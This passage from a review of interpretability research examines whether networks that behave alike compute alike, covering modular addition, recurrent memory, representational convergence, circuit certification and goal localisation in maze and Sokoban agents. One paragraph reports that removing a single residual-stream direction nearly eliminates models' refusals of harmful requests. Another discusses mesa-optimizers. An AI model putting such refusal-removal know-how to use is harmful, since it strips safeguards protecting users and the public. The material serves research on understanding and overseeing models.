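and similarly for the sine. It then gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is correct.

The pizza algorithm takes the average of the two points instead:

$$\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

This point lies inside the circle, on a line at half the required angle, but it may be on either side of the center. Doubling its angle solves both problems, because it gives the full angle and turns a half-turn error into a full turn. The resulting score is

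$$\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos w(a+b-c).$$

ReLU neurons can double an angle without multiplying anything. Suppose the average is at distance $\rho$ from the center and at angle $\theta$. A neuron with preferred direction $\phi$ responds with $\mathrm{ReLU}(\rho\cos(\theta - \phi))$ and pushes the output in direction $2\phi$. If many neurons have evenly spaced preferred directions, their combined output points in direction $2\theta$. Zhong and colleagues had checked this step only by running every input through the layer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains it as numerical integration, in which the sum over neurons approximates an integral over all directions. Sixteen evenly spaced neurons come within 4 percent of the exact result. The spacing can start at any angle, so the layer doesn't need a neuron with any particular preferred direction.

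The algorithm a network learns depends partly on how it can combine its inputs. The clock algorithm has to multiply them, while the pizza algorithm needs only something like an absolute value, which ReLU neurons compute easily. Transformers with fixed, uniform attention learn the pizza algorithm. A single network can also contain both algorithms.

The clock and the pizza give the same answers but different scores. When $n = 59$ and $k = 1$, two numbers that differ by 29 are almost opposite each other on the circle. Their average is near the center, so the pizza's score for the correct answer is only 0.03, compared with 1 for the clock. Trained networks use several frequencies, so one can make up for a low score at another. With $k = 2$, the same two numbers are neighbors on the circle, and the pizza's score is almost 1. Behavior therefore distinguishes the clock from the pizza if the output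 includes the scores, but not if it is only the final answer.

### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single algorithm. It models that algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder alone fits a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only 10 is in both sets.

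McCracken and colleagues claim that networks do this approximately. For addition modulo 13, a neuron with frequency 5 that responds most to 0 responds almost as much to 5 and 8, then somewhat less to 3 and 10. These numbers are close together once the circle is reordered in steps of 8. They call such a group an approximate coset. Neurons with another frequency pick out a different group around the right answer, and adding up the evidence from a few frequencies clearly singles out that answer. After the reordering, neurons from a clock network, a pizza network and a plain feedforward network look alike.

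The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. With four random frequencies and a modulus of $n = 59$, the probability is at least one half that the correct answer outscores every wrong one by more than a tenth of the correct answer's score. Eight frequencies are enough for the same result with a modulus a hundred times larger. McCracken and colleagues trained feedforward networks and transformers with one to four layers on many moduli, and the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of $n$, as predicted.

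The task doesn't require this regularity, since one frequency would be enough to get every answer right, though by a small margin. Feedforward networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding of their inputs instead use all of the roughly $n/2$ available frequencies. Adding a layer or a learned embedding sharply reduces the number. Networks that compute the same answers can differ greatly in how many internal quantities they use, but the number is predictable within a given type of network.

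The difference between clock and pizza can still matter. McCracken and colleagues describe an abstract algorithm as a template that leaves room for different implementations, and an intervention acts on the implementation. The same edit can therefore affect two networks differently even when they share the "universal" algorithm. Suppose that a clock and a pizza each use frequencies 1 and 2, and a researcher deletes frequency 2. For two numbers that differ by 29, the clock loses half of its score for the right answer, which falls from 2 to 1, while the pizza loses nearly all of its score, which falls from 1.03 to 0.03.

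The dispute is partly about how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. All networks that compute the same function are the same if only the function counts, but no two are the same if every detail does. Calling two networks the same is informative when it predicts something that the function alone doesn't, as the count of frequencies does. For locating a goal, the useful level of detail is the one at which the same edit has the same effect in all networks that count as the same.

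Researchers can also disagree about what networks trained under the same conditions have learned. McCracken and colleagues recount that one group explained networks trained to compose permutations (reorderings of a list) as multiplying matrices, while a second group found circuits built on cosets in networks trained the same way. Some of the differences reported in this literature may come from the analysts rather than the networks.

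### Recurrent networks that remember a number

Recurrent networks have more freedom than this, because the timing of each unit's activity can also vary. Neuroscientists call it degeneracy when different structures perform the same function. Qian and Pehlevan (2026) study degeneracy in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, using a task simple enough to analyze by hand. A linear recurrent network receives a brief pulse of size $z$ and has to output $z$ after a delay. Its output at all other times is unconstrained.

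One solution is a single unit whose connection to itself offsets its natural decay, so that it simply holds the number. Another is a chain. In a chain of two units, the pulse arrives at the first unit, which drives the second, and the output comes from the second:

$$\dot x_1 = -a\,x_1, \qquad \dot x_2 = -a\,x_2 + k\,x_1.$$

With the right size of input weight, the output equals $z$ exactly when it is needed.

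If $z$ were the location of a target, a researcher might want to know which unit stores it. The answer is always the same in the first network, but in the chain it depends on the time. Silencing the chain's first unit a tenth of the way through the delay removes 90 percent of the final output, and silencing it nine tenths of the way through removes 10 percent. The figures are reversed for the second unit.

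The more active unit may have less influence on the output. If $k = 20$, halfway through the delay the second unit is ten times as active as the first, but a small disturbance to the first unit changes the output ten times as much as the same disturbance to the second. Qian and Pehlevan find the same mismatch in the larger networks they optimized to use little activity. Keeping only the strongest patterns of activity, a common way to summarize recordings, would discard the ones with the most influence on the output.

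The solution a network learns depends on the penalties used in training and on the starting weights. A strong penalty on the weights leads to the single persistent pattern, at least for longer delays, and so does ordinary gradient descent from small starting weights. A penalty on activity leads to long chains that stay quiet during the delay and amplify the signal just before the network uses it. In an approximate analysis, reducing the penalty on weights relative to activity by a factor of 10,000 lengthens the best chain tenfold. Larger networks allow longer chains, so they have more possible solutions here unless something penalizes using them.

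Robustness to noise in the units disfavors the chains, because a network that amplifies a faint signal also amplifies noise. In the linear feedforward theory of Braun and colleagues, by contrast, low activity and robustness to weight noise favored the same solutions. Efficiency and robustness can therefore favor different organizations, so requiring both does not always narrow the choice to one.

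These networks recall the same number, but their outputs before and after recall differ. Kalman's theorem implies that these outputs must differ, because a chain of two units can't be a change of coordinates of a single unit. Much of this degeneracy would disappear if the task specified the whole output.

Nonlinear networks also vary in how they solve a task. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical hyperparameters (the settings of the architecture and training) found qualitatively different solutions to several tasks. These solutions fell into a handful of classes, and the networks' activity on the trained inputs partly predicted the class. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained to switch between rhythms also developed several internal structures,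 despite having the same task and measure of error. But the neurons that produced the slow theta rhythm formed a relatively independent population, and this feature largely persisted across runs.

Ordinary training may also understate the variety of internal solutions to a task. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) searches for solutions that standard training tends to miss because it is biased toward simple ones. If a hundred networks trained with one procedure are similar, that is evidence about the procedure, and other procedures may produce different solutions.

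### The case for convergence

The best-known counterargument is the platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from pictures and another from text. Their evidence was that the measured similarity between vision models and language models rose with the models' ability.

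Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the rise in similarity scores with model size came from how similarity was measured. Larger models have wider layers, and some similarity scores grow with width even when the representations are unrelated. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so the best score rises by chance as the number of pairs grows.

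To correct for both effects, they measured chance scores for 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned pictures. For each pair, they repeatedly shuffled which caption belonged to which picture, found the best match among the layers each time, and set the zero point near the top of the resulting scores. For example, if a pair scores 0.5 and the chance threshold is 0.4, the corrected score is $0.1/0.6$, or about 0.17.

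After the correction, the results depended on the measure. Centered kernel alignment compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the samples, and its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Mutual nearest neighbors counts how many of each sample's ten closest samples in one model are also among its ten closest in the other. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on shared neighborhoods and not on a shared global geometry. They write that the global trend "largely disappears", which is a little strong for a correlation of 0.45.

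*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things, because the neighbor measure is local and ignores distances, while the other measure is global and uses them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it links all the samples into the tree with the smallest total length, then counts the links that two models' trees share. On the same 204 pairs, this measure also rose with the models' size, and it closely tracked the neighbor measure, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

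However, the high correlation is weaker evidence for global agreement than it seems, because much of the tree reflects local structure. The shortest tree always includes the link from each sample to its nearest neighbor. A tree of 1,024 samples has 1,023 links, and at least 512 of them are nearest-neighbor links. Two models that agreed only about nearest neighbors would therefore share at least half of their links.

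The result about distances is more convincing. You and colleagues kept the same neighbors and links but gave less credit when the two models disagreed about a distance. Both measures fell to between 35 and 40 percent of their original values at a setting where a 10 percent disagreement removes about 60 percent of the credit. Stricter settings always lower the scores, but the rise with model size also flattened. The same pattern appeared in 143 pairs of video and text models. Larger models seem to agree increasingly about which things are similar, but much less about how similar they are.

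### What the measures count as the same

Networks A and B, the two cart controllers that always take the same actions, can look different or identical inside depending on the measure used to compare them. A's units carried $\hat x$ and $r$, and B's carried $\hat x + \tfrac12 r$ and $\tfrac12\hat x + r$. Suppose $(\hat x, r)$ equals $(0, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.6)$ in three situations. In A, the third situation is closest to the first, at a distance of 0.85 against 1 for the second. In B, the second is closest, at 1.12 against 1.27 for the third. Canonical correlation analysis ignores invertible linear changes, so it would rate the two networks as identical.

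Identical behavior is neither necessary nor sufficient for two networks to represent the same inputs as similar. A vision model and a language model compute entirely different functions, yet their internal representations partly match in which scenes are close together. The cause of this match must be something in the data or the training that affects both models.

These measures also provide little evidence about goals, so two models could look almost identical by every one of them and still pursue different goals. The measures compare how models represent pictures and captions, and two agents can use the same knowledge for different ends. A score averaged over many samples and directions can also miss a small part of the activity that has a large effect on the output, like the first unit of the chain.

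The evidence that networks converge is largely compatible with the evidence that they vary, because the two concern different properties. Large models represent roughly the same relations among inputs, and networks that add modulo $n$ use a predictable number of frequencies. Neither result determines which units carry a quantity or what happens when someone changes those units. The navigation agents, the clock and pizza networks, and the recurrent networks differ in these respects.

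### From many runs to one network

Differences between training runs don't show that any single network lacks a localized goal, since a hundred networks might each store a setpoint in one unit, but a different unit in each network. Agreement between runs doesn't show localization either, since the networks might all spread the setpoint over the same pattern of units. A researcher who can examine and edit a network's weights doesn't have to infer its organization from its behavior or from other networks trained on the same task.

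These differences limit what a researcher can infer about one network from another. Finding where one network represents its target only suggests where another might, even if both have the same architecture, training data and score. Features shared across runs are a better guide, but their reliability depends on the number of runs. If all eight runs of an architecture are independent and share some structure, up to 31 percent of future runs could still lack it, at the 95 percent confidence level. This estimate applies only to networks trained in the same way. In the navigation agents, changing the critic altered the beliefs that the actors learned to represent, even though the actors' architecture stayed the same.

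## Interventions on trained networks and claims to have found a goal

Two networks that no behavioral test can tell apart may be easy to tell apart by recording a single unit inside them. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) build such a pair and work out how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a network's internal workings.

### One recording breaks the tie

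Every unit in both networks is either on or off and makes random errors. The first network is recurrent and has four units. Each unit reads the other three and switches on if an odd number of them are on, a rule called parity. The units follow this rule 78 to 85 percent of the time. The input is the starting state of unit 1, and the output is the state of unit 1 two updates later. After the first update, units 2, 3 and 4 each hold the parity of three starting values, one of which is the input. Unit 1 then takes the parity of these three results. The other starting values each appear twice and cancel, so only the input is left.

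The second network is a chain in which unit 2 copies unit 1 and unit 3 then copies unit 2. Each copy is correct 69.7 percent of the time. In both networks, the output matches the input about 58 percent of the time, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output can tell them apart. This match is weaker than the one between the cart's controllers, which agree at every step, because it holds only when the output is read after two updates. But He and colleagues prove that, for any delay chosen in advance, every recurrent network has a feed-forward network that matches it in this way.

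Suppose the experimenter sets all four starting states and reads unit 2 after one update, through a sensor that is wrong 10 percent of the time. If exactly one of units 3 and 4 starts on, unit 2 matches the input with probability 0.26 in the recurrent network and 0.66 in the chain. Otherwise the probabilities are 0.74 and 0.66. The evidence from one trial is the logarithm of the ratio of the result's probabilities under the two networks. If the recurrent network is the real one, this averages 0.17 per trial over all the starting states. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 requires a total of $\log 20$, or about 3.0, which takes about 17 trials.

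### The cost of establishing a claim

The same calculation extends to any claim about a network's mechanism. He and colleagues define the claim's information distance as

$$D^* = \max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta'}\ \sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta^a \,\|\, P_{\theta'}^a\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the true mechanism, and $\theta'$ ranges over the mechanisms for which the claim is false. Each $a$ is a type of experiment, and $w_a$ is the share of trials that use it. The KL term is the average evidence per trial against $\theta'$, which was 0.17 in the example. So $D^*$ is the average evidence per trial against the $\theta'$ that is hardest to rule out, when the experimenter divides the trials as well as possible.

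Suppose the experimenter accepts a probability $\alpha$ of asserting a false claim. Any procedure that is sure to assert the claim when it is true then needs at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials on average. If $D^* = 0$, no procedure can assert the claim with a probability above $\alpha$, even after a billion trials. This is the situation of someone who wants to prove from behavior alone that the first network is recurrent, because the chain is a false alternative that predicts exactly the same results. The 17 trials with a recording rule out only that one chain. Ruling out every alternative takes more, since some alternatives resemble the true mechanism more closely.

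Recording some of the internal units may not be enough either. In parity networks with two unrecorded units, recordings of any length can reveal at most the product of two reliability numbers, one for each unrecorded unit. The cart's gains similarly merged into a single multiplier. Setting one of the unrecorded units by hand once is enough to distinguish networks that have the same product.

### Circuits behind equal accuracy

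He and colleagues apply this method to circuits, meaning small sets of components that carry the information needed for a task. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to classify whether a binary sequence contains an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100 percent accuracy. To find which units carry the parity, they ran a network on two different prefixes separately, copied some units' activations from the second run into the first, and then gave the network a common ending. The swap succeeds if the output is the parity of the second prefix followed by that ending. The smallest set of units for which the swap succeeds more than 90 percent of the time has two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

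They also tested language models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is the name that isn't repeated. They replaced the outputs of attention heads at the last word with those from a second prompt that repeats the other name. They had to replace three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of five other models with the same architecture. Those five differ from one another only in their random seeds, but at a stricter threshold of 95 percent, some require two heads and others three. The training recipe might explain some of the difference between GPT-2 small and the other five, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 small and another group trained the rest.

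The number of heads is an unstable measure because it changes whenever the best set of some size crosses the threshold. At the 95 percent threshold, one model went from two heads to three and back during the second half of its training, while its accuracy barely changed. Success rates closer to the threshold also take more swaps to verify, and halving the gap roughly quadruples the lower bound on the number needed. To show at $\alpha = 0.05$ that a swap succeeds more than 90 percent of the time, the bound is about 1,260 swaps if the true rate is 92 percent and about 5,200 if it is 91 percent. In practice, the procedure took between 3.5 and 19 times the bound.

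The largest test covered seven instruction-tuned language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each experiment, the researchers recorded the claim, the candidate heads and the expected number of swaps. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 swaps each, and 89 percent of these counts fell within the predicted range. Most of the claims had the form "at most $k$ heads are enough". Showing that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every smaller set, and doing this for all the pairs of heads in a model took 100,000 to 300,000 swaps. Together, the two kinds of claim sometimes give an exact count. For example, recalling a country's capital takes exactly two heads in the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and exactly three in the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion, although all three models answer at least 99.9 percent of the questions correctly.

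A certificate is a clear improvement on the usual practice of estimating a circuit's success rate from a batch of prompts. On 100 prompts, that practice led to claims that were false by half a percentage point 38 percent of the time. But a certificate covers only one kind of swap, one population of prompts and one threshold. It establishes that the chosen heads can change the answer, not that they represent a goal. The swaps happen at the last word, just before the model answers, so heads that only pass on a finished answer would also qualify. Similarly, copying the cart's motor command from one run into a second would always make the cart act as it did in the first. That would be true of every realization of the controller, so it wouldn't reveal where the setpoint is.

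Five of the models tested refused between 65 and 91 percent of harmful requests. Removing a single direction from the residual stream lowered this to at most 1.4 percent, and adding such a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5 percent of harmless requests. This is strong evidence that refusing depends on one direction, but it doesn't establish what else the edits changed. The scoring counts a response as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contain a refusal phrase, so a model that had started writing nonsense would also count as no longer refusing.

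### Reading a goal from the activations

Claims to have found a goal inside a trained network vary in strength. The weakest is that a decoder can read the goal from the network's activations. A stronger claim is that a specified part of the network carries the goal. The strongest is that editing this part redirects the network's behavior without changing what the network represents about its surroundings.

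Even the weakest claim can be true of one network and false of another that behaves identically. A decoder could recover the setpoint from network A, one of the small cart networks, but not from network C, which takes the same actions but encodes only the difference between the setpoint and the estimate. A researcher can test for this by raising the setpoint and the estimate by the same amount and recording the hidden units, since this changes A's activations but not C's.

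In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to decode a goal from the language model GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the model a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. A small neural network used the model's activations at the end of the prompt to label each square as wall, open, agent or goal, and was correct for about 70 percent of them. On the largest grids, its predicted goal location was on average less than two squares from the actual goal. A linear decoder labeled 39 percent of squares correctly, compared with 76 percent for the neural network on the same grids.

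About 58 percent of the model's wrong moves would have been optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many errors come from an inaccurate representation of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but 87 percent of the model's moves are optimal on the true map, compared with about 82 percent on the decoded map. The true map therefore predicts the moves better, and the decoded map does not fully account for what the model acted on. Allowing several candidate squares for the agent and the goal raises the decoded map's figure above 87 percent, but it also lets more moves count as optimal.

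The decoded information also depends on when the researcher reads it. After the model has written out its reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map falls from 75 to 60 percent, while the accuracy of a separate decoder for the next move rises from 42 to 66 percent. A decoder can also miss influences it has no label for. Decoding the goal square, for example, would not have revealed the effect of a useless key that the researchers put in the grid. The model picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward it.

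Arghal and colleagues then tried to change the model's moves by swapping in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Swaps in a single layer, at the tokens that the decoders had read, had no useful effect. The model's choice of move changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the move. These swaps do little to locate the goal, because replacing every layer at the grid tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, and replacing every layer at the token just before the move supplies the other run's answer directly. Arghal and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary and leave causal links as an open problem.

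Poetry is a simpler test because the second line of a couplet has a short-term target, the rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of language models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a linear probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the end of the first line. But when they replaced those activations, the rhyme changed in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The other models kept using the rhyme word itself, which was still available earlier in the text. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads accounted for about 90 percent of the transfer of rhyme information to the end of the line. The probe's success therefore did not show which model used the information.

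Other studies report conflicting results about the line break. An earlier experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku found that changing the planned rhyme worked only at the line break. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found that edits there had no effect on the rhyme in open models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering at the line break does work, though somewhat less well than steering at the last word of the first line. Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. Adding a steering vector tests whether a position can influence the rhyme, whereas swapping in ordinary activations from another couplet tests whether it normally does.

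If a model plans a rhyme in advance, changing the planned rhyme should also change the words leading up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested this by steering the features for the rhyme and comparing the new line with the old one. The earlier words changed by more than random sampling would explain in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. The effect in the larger models is better evidence of a plan than a successful probe is, because steering changed words generated before the rhyme.

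### Finding the part that carries it

The claim that the setpoint is in the second hidden unit is true of network A but false of network B, which takes the same actions but mixes the setpoint with the position in both units. One way to test the claim is to copy the second unit's activation from a situation with the same setpoint but a different position. If the unit carries only the setpoint, the action should not change. Suppose the setpoint is 10 and the cart is at 0, so both networks take the action 5. If the copied activation comes from a situation with the cart at 4, A still takes the action 5, but B takes the action 7.

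*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is an early study that used a version of this test on a trained agent, a network that moves through mazes toward a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances measured in the maze predict which it will do with 82 percent accuracy, compared with 71 percent for always guessing the cheese.

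A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found 11 that are most active where the cheese is. They then replaced the activations of these channels with activations from other mazes and checked the network's preferred move at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The preferred move changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was at a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was at the same place. So the channels mainly carry the position of the cheese, but also something else. The 40 percent is harder to interpret, because moving the real cheese wouldn't always change the best move either.

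Placing real cheese at a square attracts the network more reliably than editing the 11 channels does, which suggests that other parts of the network also respond to the cheese. Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as redundant and distributed. A researcher who removed the information about the cheese from these channels therefore could not assume that the network had stopped pursuing it.

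*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a more detailed result for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent network that learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game or search procedure. The researchers classify 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels. High activity at a square in one of these channels means that the agent or a box will later leave that square in a particular direction.

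Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of puzzles the agent solved by 58 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by about 10 percent. Since the two groups differ in size, the researchers also erased what was stored in 37 randomly chosen path channels, which still reduced it by 41 percent. This is good evidence that the path channels hold the plan, and the researchers found similar mechanisms in four more networks trained from different starting weights. The plan is in a specifiable part of the network, but that part includes more than half of the channels, so the plan meets only part of the definition of localized.

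### Changing the goal without changing the beliefs

An edit can send an agent to a new place by changing its goal or by changing its information about where things are. Suppose two agents go to the cheese in every maze and correctly report its position. The first has one memory cell for the cheese's position and another for the agent's destination, which normally copies the first cell. The second has a single cell that controls both its movements and its report. If a researcher overwrites the first agent's destination cell, the agent goes elsewhere but still reports the cheese's position correctly. Overwriting the second agent's cell changes its report too, so the edit has altered what the agent represents about the world. The claim that the edit changed only the agent's goal is therefore true only of the first agent, and a researcher can tell the two cases apart by checking the report after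 the edit.

The maze network produces no such report. Mini and colleagues set one of the 32,768 activations in that layer to a high value, and the network often went to the corresponding place in the maze. This is a striking degree of control, but either of the two imaginary agents could have responded the same way. Another of their edits weakened the network's pursuit of cheese, and they note that it often had the same effect as preventing the network from perceiving the cheese. This suggests that the edit changed the network's information about the cheese rather than the strength of any goal of reaching it. A decoder on later layers could replace the missing report if researchers also showed that the network uses the information the decoder extracts.

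The edits also gave the researchers only partial control over the network. They measured the typical probability of a correct move along the direct path to the chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this probability averaged 0.65 when they edited one activation and 0.70 when they edited one in each of the 11 channels. At 0.65 per move, the network would complete only about 1 percent of ten-move paths without a mistake, though it could recover from a wrong turn. The edits worked worst for squares far from the route to the top right corner.

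Two other edits came closer to changing what the network pursues. Mini and colleagues measured how adding cheese to a maze changed the network's activations, and called this difference the cheese vector. They made a similar vector for the top right corner. Subtracting the cheese vector made moves toward the cheese less likely, and adding the corner vector made moves toward the corner more likely, but adding the first or subtracting the second had no effect. If each vector controlled the strength of a preference, it should have worked in both directions.

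Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) redirected the Sokoban agent's behavior more fully in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They designed levels with a short route and a long one. They trained linear probes to read the agent's planned moves at each square, then added the probes' directions to the activations to make the agent plan the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rate for each of the network's three layers, along with the results for random directions.

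| Edited route | Direction added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | From a trained probe | 95 | 90 | 99 |
| The agent's | Random | 34 | 30 | 28 |
| A box's | From a trained probe | 56 | 73 | 81 |
| A box's | Random | 32 | 31 | 4 |

To solve a level by the long route, the agent still had to handle the walls and the other boxes correctly, so the edits must have left most of its information about the level usable. Among the trained agents discussed here, this result comes closest to the strongest claim. But the edits changed the agent's plan for reaching its goal, not the goal itself, which was still to get the boxes onto the targets. Edits along random directions also worked fairly often, perhaps because any disturbance of the short route can be enough to send the agent the other way.

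How completely an edit controls behavior is a poor guide to whether it changes a goal. Taufeeque and colleagues measured how often they could change an agent's action by editing each group of channels. They succeeded 99.7 percent of the time with channels that hold only the next move, 86 percent with those that hold the paths of boxes, and 53 percent with those that hold the agent's own path. The channels nearest the output gave the most control. For the agent's path, editing with a probe's directions succeeded only 21 percent of the time, which the researchers attribute to probes giving weight to channels that correlate with the plan without causing it.

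Training a controller for the activations can give more control than editing them by hand. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) started with models that had learned to predict agents' actions without being told the agents' goals. A linear controller applied near the middle of such a model was enough to make it carry out long plans toward a chosen goal. Applying several controllers in sequence produced combinations of goals that had not occurred in training. These results show that the middle layers are a good place to steer the model, but not that the unedited model stores a goal of its own there, because a model that predicts many different agents has to be able to produce behavior for many goals.

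*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes an experiment that separates beliefs from goals. An observer model watches an agent move and predicts where it is going. The observer has one channel for the agent's beliefs and another for its desires. The experiment edits one channel, puts a simulated agent into the same altered mental state, and checks whether the agent chooses the goal that the observer now predicts. The paper warns that accurate predictions alone would not establish that the two channels have separate causal roles. However, the separation was built into the observer, and the channels describe another agent's goals rather than its own. A researcher studying an ordinary trained agent would first have to find two such channels.

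### Goals without a location

An agent can have a stable preference that no part of it stores. Taufeeque and colleagues found an example in the Sokoban agent, which usually takes the shorter of two routes. Training penalized every step, but the activity of the path channels doesn't reflect a route's length. The agent builds its plans outward from the boxes and the targets, a few squares at a time, so a short route connects the two first and then suppresses the alternatives. No activation or single weight encodes the preference for short routes. It comes from the speed at which routes grow, and the researchers could use this to make the agent take the longer route.

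They conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, a term that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues goals by internal reasoning. The evidence for the reasoning is strong, since they traced much of it to particular weights. They also call the activity of the path channels a learned value function, a rating of how good each move is. That description is looser, as they partly acknowledge, because the activity doesn't track the agent's expected reward.

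Some philosophers and computer scientists would say that the search for a goal's location is misguided anyway. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness is not an objective property of a system, and that measuring it reveals only how well a formal model fits the system. One reason it gives is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Finding the channels that track the cheese doesn't settle which of these goals the maze network has. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) builds on a similar view, Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which holds roughly that treating a system as if it had goals can give better or worse predictions, but that there is no observer-independent fact about whether it has them.

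On this view, a distributed goal is as legitimate as any other if attributing it to the system predicts what the system will do. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach. Its agents learn to pursue one object, or two different objects in successive stages of training. The researchers describe the agents' goals with a few variables that change in regular ways during training, and use this description to try to predict the agents' behavior in unfamiliar environments. These variables belong to the researchers' model of the agent, and no part of the network has to correspond to them.

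Much of this seems right. Functionally equivalent networks behave identically in every environment, so someone who only wants to forecast behavior can ignore their internal differences. Network C also steers to the setpoint exactly as network A does, so it would be odd to deny that C has a goal just because both its units carry a mixture.

But the reply is weaker if the predictions have to cover interventions on the network itself. Moving the cheese or changing the setpoint changes the input, so equivalent networks respond in the same way. But when a unit was silenced, the same edit made networks A and B take the cart to different places. A theory that predicts both results has to describe how each network computes its actions, even if it never mentions a goal.

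The Sokoban agent shows that such a description can be useful when the goal is spread out. Taufeeque and colleagues knew which weights extend a route, so they could strengthen those weights by a factor of 1.4 to make longer routes persist. The agent, which had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, then solved a 40 by 40 level. They could make this edit without the goal being stored in a single place, but they had to know this particular network's weights. A network that played the same moves by another method might have responded differently to the same change.
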